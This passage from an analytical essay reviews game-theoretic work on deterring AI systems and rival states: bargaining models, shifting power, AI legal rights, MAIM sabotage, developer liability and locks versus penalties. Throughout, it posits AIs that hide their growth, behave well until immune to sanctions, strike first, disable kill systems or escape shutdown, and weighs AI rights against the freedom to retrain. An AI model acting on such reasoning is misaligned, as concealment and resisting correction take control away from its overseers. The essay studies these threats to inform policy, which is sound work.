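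In the first row, two thirds of the concession comes from the humans' ability to hurt the AI and one third from their chance of beating it. In the second row, the humans are just as likely to win, but fighting does the AI a tenth as much damage, so the most it would concede falls from 15 percent to 6. The last row shows Thompson's immune AI. Goldstein deducts the damage of war from the winner's prize instead of subtracting it separately, which barely changes the figures (14.5 and 5.95 percent).

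These figures are upper limits. If the humans would also lose 5 percent of the pot by going to war, they would gain nothing on average from fighting, so they would accept even 1 percent instead. The model does not determine where between 0 and 15 percent the two sides would settle.

Peace in this model can require large concessions from humans. If humans started with 90 percent of the pot, the AI in the first row would rather fight, which is worth 85 percent of the pot to it, than keep its 10 percent. To avoid a war, humans would have to give it at least another 75 percent of the pot.

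Fighting always destroys something, so the two sides fight only if some obstacle prevents a deal. One such obstacle may be disagreement about who would win. If humans put their chance of winning at 30 percent, they would refuse anything below 25 percent, and the AI in the first row would offer at most 15. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, there has been no earlier war with an AI to learn from, and some people will not believe that a machine can be an opponent. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

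### A bargain that the AI will outgrow

Even if both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, they may fight because those odds are about to change. Suppose they are disputing a resource that yields one unit this year and one next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. Humans would have a 0.8 chance of winning this year, and each side would lose 0.2 units by fighting. By next year the AI will be so much stronger that humans will have a 0.05 chance of winning, and the AI would lose only 0.01 units by fighting.

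A war this year is worth 1.4 to the humans (0.8 × 2 − 0.2). Peace is worth at most 1.06, which is all of this year's unit plus the 0.06 that the AI would concede next year. The humans therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AI offers them this year.

Both sides would do better than in a war if humans took all of this year's unit and half of next year's. Humans would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, whereas a war is worth only 0.2 to the AI. But next year the AI will have no reason to hand over more than 0.06, whatever it promised, and both sides know this now.

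A rule that humans enforce with sanctions may work only while they can still punish the AI. An AI that expects to be immune in three years may obey the rule perfectly until then, so people can learn little from its obedience about what it will do afterward. The better they understand this, the more tempted they will be to shut it down while they still can. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for much the same reason, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength.

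Whether the humans have reason to attack depends heavily on how fast the balance of power shifts. If their chance of winning fell only to 0.7 next year, and a war would then reduce the AI's payoff by 0.1, the AI would concede up to 0.8. Peace could then be worth as much as 1.8 to the humans, and they would have no reason to attack. In later work that Goldstein cites, Fearon argued that rational parties can often avoid war by bargaining during a gradual shift like this. The weaker side still ends up with very little.

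Goldstein doubts that the shift would be gradual. AI models have sometimes gained an ability suddenly as developers trained them with more computing power, and AI systems that help design their successors could speed up progress.

An AI that foresees an attack may strike first. It may also hide how fast it is growing, because the humans in the example attack only if they expect their chances to fall steeply. People who know that an AI has this motive will distrust reassuring test results, and might then attack an AI that really is growing slowly.

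The terms of some bargains change the balance of power between the parties. The Golan Heights gave whichever army held them such an advantage that, according to Fearon, no compromise over them was possible. An off-switch may pose a similar problem, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later dispute and so cannot count on keeping whatever people gave it in return.

### Keeping a small fight small

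An AI will treat a small sanction as small only if it expects people to stop there. Armies have often limited their wars because both sides recognised the same stopping places. Schelling's examples include coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. But Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians and no territory, and that its data centres may be in human cities.

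He illustrates the danger with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both sides do best when both limit the war, but a side should limit it only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he recommends better tests of militarily useful abilities, war games that include AI, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. He would limit sudden shifts by capping the growth of AI abilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. To create stopping places, he borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing price lists for acts of war. A list might match each human city with a computing cluster, so that an AI would know in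 advance which cluster it would lose if it attacked a given city.

He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. This would give humans something to threaten. An AI whose data centres were all in one known place would have a higher c than one spread across the world's computers, which is a good reason to expect an AI to decline the offer or keep copies elsewhere.

Democracies have seldom fought one another, so he suggests bringing AIs into democratic states or helping them build one. But those democracies had human voters, who die in wars and pay for them, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain among AI voters who could restore themselves from a backup.

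The cap on growth looks like the most important of these measures, because it is the only one that stops the humans' chances from falling. But AI developers and their governments would have to obey it, and they have strong reasons not to.

### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein suggest changing what the AI stands to lose. They start with an AI that is roughly as capable as humans and that the law treats as its developer's property. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disable it permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

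| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each ends with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This result depends only on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact values.

Salib and Goldstein compare an AI that already expects the worst to a criminal who faces execution and so has no reason to avoid further crimes.

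The zinc game shows how quickly this expectation weakens a threat. If a sanction works 60 percent of the time, theft is worth −8 to the AI on average and trade is worth 4, so the AI trades. Now suppose that its developer may shut it down even if it behaves well, that a shutdown is worth −20 to it, and that if it steals and evades the sanction, it also escapes the developer. If an honest AI has only a 40 percent chance of survival, honesty is worth about −10, so it does better by stealing. The sanction deters it only if an honest AI has at least an even chance of survival. People who want to deter an AI must therefore be able to promise to leave it alone if it behaves.

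Promising not to delete an AI is a weak solution. Salib and Goldstein model a law that forbids the worst treatment of AIs but still lets developers make them work. An obedient AI then gets a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it gets from mutual attack, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone. But this depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI enough to make it obey and still gain by making it work. Any protection they gave the AI would also reduce their own profits, so it would expect them to withdraw the protection eventually.

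Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, all of which companies already have. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court would make either side pay for breaking the agreement. Anyone could take what the AI had earned if it had no property rights, and a developer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms if it had no right to sue.

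A contract not to rebel would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful rebellion. Small contracts matter because each leaves both sides slightly richer and able to trade again, and an attack would end that trade.

They also make smaller penalties possible. A court can fine an AI that owns money, or bar it from some kinds of business as it would a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to enforce further duties. An AI would be forbidden to invest in weapons or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to record how it used its computing power. They would base each fine on how much closer the offence had brought the AI to being ungovernable, because an AI that secretly upgrades itself may not yet have harmed anyone.

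### How patient a trading partner must be

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more than the attack, so both sides should keep trading. They leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed.

It can do more than that. With a discount factor of 0.999 per round, trade that lasts forever is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, and no number of rounds will bring it up to 5,000. Trade is worth more than the attack only if

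3/(1 − δ) > 5,000,

which requires a discount factor δ above 0.9994.

The required discount factor of 0.9994 is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. If they trade once a year, hardly any person or company is patient enough. If they trade every day, 0.9994 per day is equivalent to about 0.80 per year, which many would meet. The payoffs are illustrative, but frequent and valuable trade makes the scheme more robust.

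The AI must also expect the trade to continue. For a perfectly patient AI, a 0.06 percent chance per round that humans will end the arrangement and shut it down has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9994. With daily trade, that is a risk of about 20 percent a year. If the AI thought the risk was higher, it would do better to attack, and it might think so whenever an election brought in a government that opposed AI rights.

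Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side still wants to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total. The AI should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI can accept up to an 83 percent chance of attack. Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could simply exploit them, because giving up the profit from exploitation would show that people mean to cooperate.

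The evidence cited to show that trade promotes peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have had less religious violence. Researchers also gave some Israelis Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side could still hurt the other.

### Whether a stronger AI would care about its rights

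A much stronger AI could ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade would have no reason to respect anyone's rights. But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to be in that position. It would need weapons that could defeat humanity quickly, using few resources and without damaging anything it wanted. It would also have to have no use for human work, even work it could do better itself.

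They also suggest deliberately raising the cost of a war with an automatic system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. People do most of their computing on ordinary chips, so they would lose much less than the AI. In the bargaining model, this would raise c even if humans could not damage the AI itself. With q at zero and c at 0.10, the AI would still concede up to 10 percent. Its best reply would be to disable the system first, or to wait until it had chip factories of its own.

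Giving AIs legal rights is a good way to deter those that people can still hurt, because it gives them future income to lose. It doesn't help with Thompson's case, because the threat works only if humans can take that income away, and Thompson assumes the AI is immune to human sanctions.

Sceptics might also doubt that law affects such conflicts, since states often ignore international law when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law would mainly guide people. A judge will not enforce an AI's contract, and a developer will not give an outdated model a bank account, unless the law requires it. That seems right, so the proposal could make humans more predictable to an AI even if the AI had no respect for the law.

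### Whether rights would get in the way of a shutdown

Rights could also protect an AI that people urgently need to stop. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, lawyers and political influence until people could no longer control it. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, an AI without rights attacks almost immediately, so rights can at worst delay the conflict.

Delaying a war can still leave humans worse off. Suppose they have an even chance of defeating today's AI but no chance once it grows stronger. Giving the AI rights then improves their chance of survival only if the resulting peace is more likely than not to last. The argument for rights also assumes that war is nearly certain without them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting position could instead be modelled as one in which each side attacks only out of fear of the other. In that case, people might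 be able to avoid war by simpler means than granting rights.

Another reply is that rights would not stop people in an emergency, because the public would soon agree to suspend the rights of an AI that had tried and failed to take over. This is probably true, but it weakens the rest of the argument. An AI that expects people to suspend its rights whenever they are frightened enough has less reason to rely on those rights, and it may be punished for what a different AI did.

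A compromise would be to keep shutdown as a penalty for serious offences and give up the power to shut an AI down for no reason. Salib and Goldstein note that even an unreliable off-switch would help keep the peace, because it makes war riskier for the AI. But developers often want to retrain a model because they have found a flaw in it, before it has done anything wrong. While they can still do this safely, the freedom to correct a model seems more valuable than the ability to deter it. This is an argument for granting rights later than Salib and Goldstein would like.

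### Threats between governments

Governments and companies are easier to threaten than an AI because they have known locations and cannot quickly copy themselves to another country. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence, and so deter one another from racing to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

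The first state to build a vastly stronger AI might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Either possibility would give its rivals reason to act. They could start with spying, then bribe insiders to tamper with the model or hack the software that trains it. If that failed, they could attack the data centres' cooling and power supply, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Burying a data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or spies.

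Hendrycks and colleagues think the greatest danger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. To keep the threats stable, they want states to agree on which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and leave them unfortified, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons.

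A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project is more credible than a threat to punish an AI after a theft. Sabotage benefits the state that carries it out by setting the project back, so the state would often want to do it even if nobody had made a threat.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that presents its author's own views, gives reasons to doubt that the threats would work. Deterrence needs a line that the other side can recognise and spies can monitor, but AI research crosses no obvious line. Models gradually become more useful to their developers, who often cannot predict what the next model will be able to do. A rival would have to judge this from abroad. Inspections would help, but a state might first have to make a successful threat to get them.

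The MIRI essay also argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore the last good saved copy of a model. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the author has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. A government that believes superintelligence would give it control of the world may keep going despite a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on its wider economy.

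In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that many of the dangers critics attribute to MAIM come from the AI race and would exist without MAIM.

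Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state facing such threats would keep racing regardless. Even if one did, they argue, the threats would slow it down, force it to spend money on defences and show how seriously its rivals took the matter. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Critics they cite put the United States and China only months apart, and with a lead that small, the leader could lose the race if it were delayed by a year. But the leader could delay its rival in the same way. Mutual sabotage might therefore give the world more time without persuading anyone to stop, and that would help only if people used the time.

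It would also be a dangerous way to buy time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if states expect AGI to bring total dominance, they have an incentive to start a war before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise to use it peacefully. This is the same problem of shifting power, with a state in place of the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and reject, the game that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Sabotage that reduced a racing state's payoff by more than 1 would make it hold back as long as its rival did. To make it hold back while its rival raced, the reduction would have to be more than 2. Threats are therefore more useful for protecting an agreement not to race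 than for ending a race already under way, and the MIRI essay accordingly recommends drawing the line early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chip factories and data centres more easily than they can judge how close a model is to doing its own research.

### Fines and lawsuits against developers

The risk of dying in a disaster might not be enough to deter developers from releasing a dangerous AI, as Tan (2026) explains in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A developer that believes its rival will release one anyway expects the same disaster whether or not it waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision and only the advantage of being first does. Tan calls the conditions in which developers go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as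 the possible disaster gets worse.

A penalty on whoever releases the AI, by contrast, still affects the decision to release it, because a developer can avoid the penalty by waiting. Tan calculates that in a race between two developers, the penalty has to equal their combined loss from the disaster, which is twice what each would lose. Making the winner share the prize would also help, because coming second would then be less bad.

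No company could pay a penalty on that scale. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to avoid it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on safety to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The spending would save society $10 billion on average. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so it would save just $500 million on average and has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the developer would pay no penalty at all.

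Tan thinks liability could still deter developers, because the mistakes that might cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which will result. The threat of having to pay for a smaller disaster would make the developer more careful to avoid both. This is plausible for accidents that vary in severity, but much less so for an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to take over.

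Governments can avoid part of the problem by punishing risky conduct before anything goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a modest example. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue. A developer that expected reporting an incident to cost more than the fine would save money by not reporting it, unless it feared scandal or a lawsuit. Some companies will obey because it is the law, but small fines can backfire. When daycare centres began fining parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late.

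The reports may be more valuable than the fines, because a government that learns within three days that an AI has tried to escape has a better chance of catching it.

### Locks or penalties

People cannot spend the same money on both punishing an AI's thefts and preventing them. Suppose humans in the zinc game can block some thefts with better locks, and the AI gets nothing from a blocked theft. Trade is worth 4 to the AI. A theft that gets through is worth 10 − 30p on average, where p is again the chance that a sanction works.

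| Chance that a sanction works (p) | Share of thefts humans must block to deter the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | None |
| 0.15 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 43% |
| 0 | 60% |

When sanctions work well, they are the better choice, because humans never have to carry out a threat that succeeds, whereas they have to maintain locks every year. As p falls, locks become the better choice. They don't depend on a credible threat, and they save zinc even when the AI is not deterred. If the AI steals anyway and humans block 43 percent of the thefts, they still keep 43 percent of the zinc on average, whereas a failed sanction only adds to their losses.

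The MIRI essay notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation. That is true of a lock on one's own warehouse, but much less true of sabotage, a form of denial that requires attacking another country's property.

The bottom row of the table may be too optimistic, because an AI that can escape every penalty can probably open most warehouses as well. Locks also offer less protection if the AI loses nothing by failing and can try again. An AI with a 60 percent chance of failure on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts.

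Locks therefore work much better if humans punish failed attempts. Suppose successful thieves always escape, but half of the failed ones suffer the penalty of 20. Humans then need to block only 30 percent of thefts instead of 60. Punishing failed thieves is also more realistic than chasing successful ones, because people can probably still catch an AI that has just failed to open a warehouse.

A careful AI would leave the warehouse alone until it was nearly certain of getting in. By then neither the lock nor the penalty would do much to stop it, so both work best while something else, such as a cap on the AI's growth, keeps it from getting that strong.
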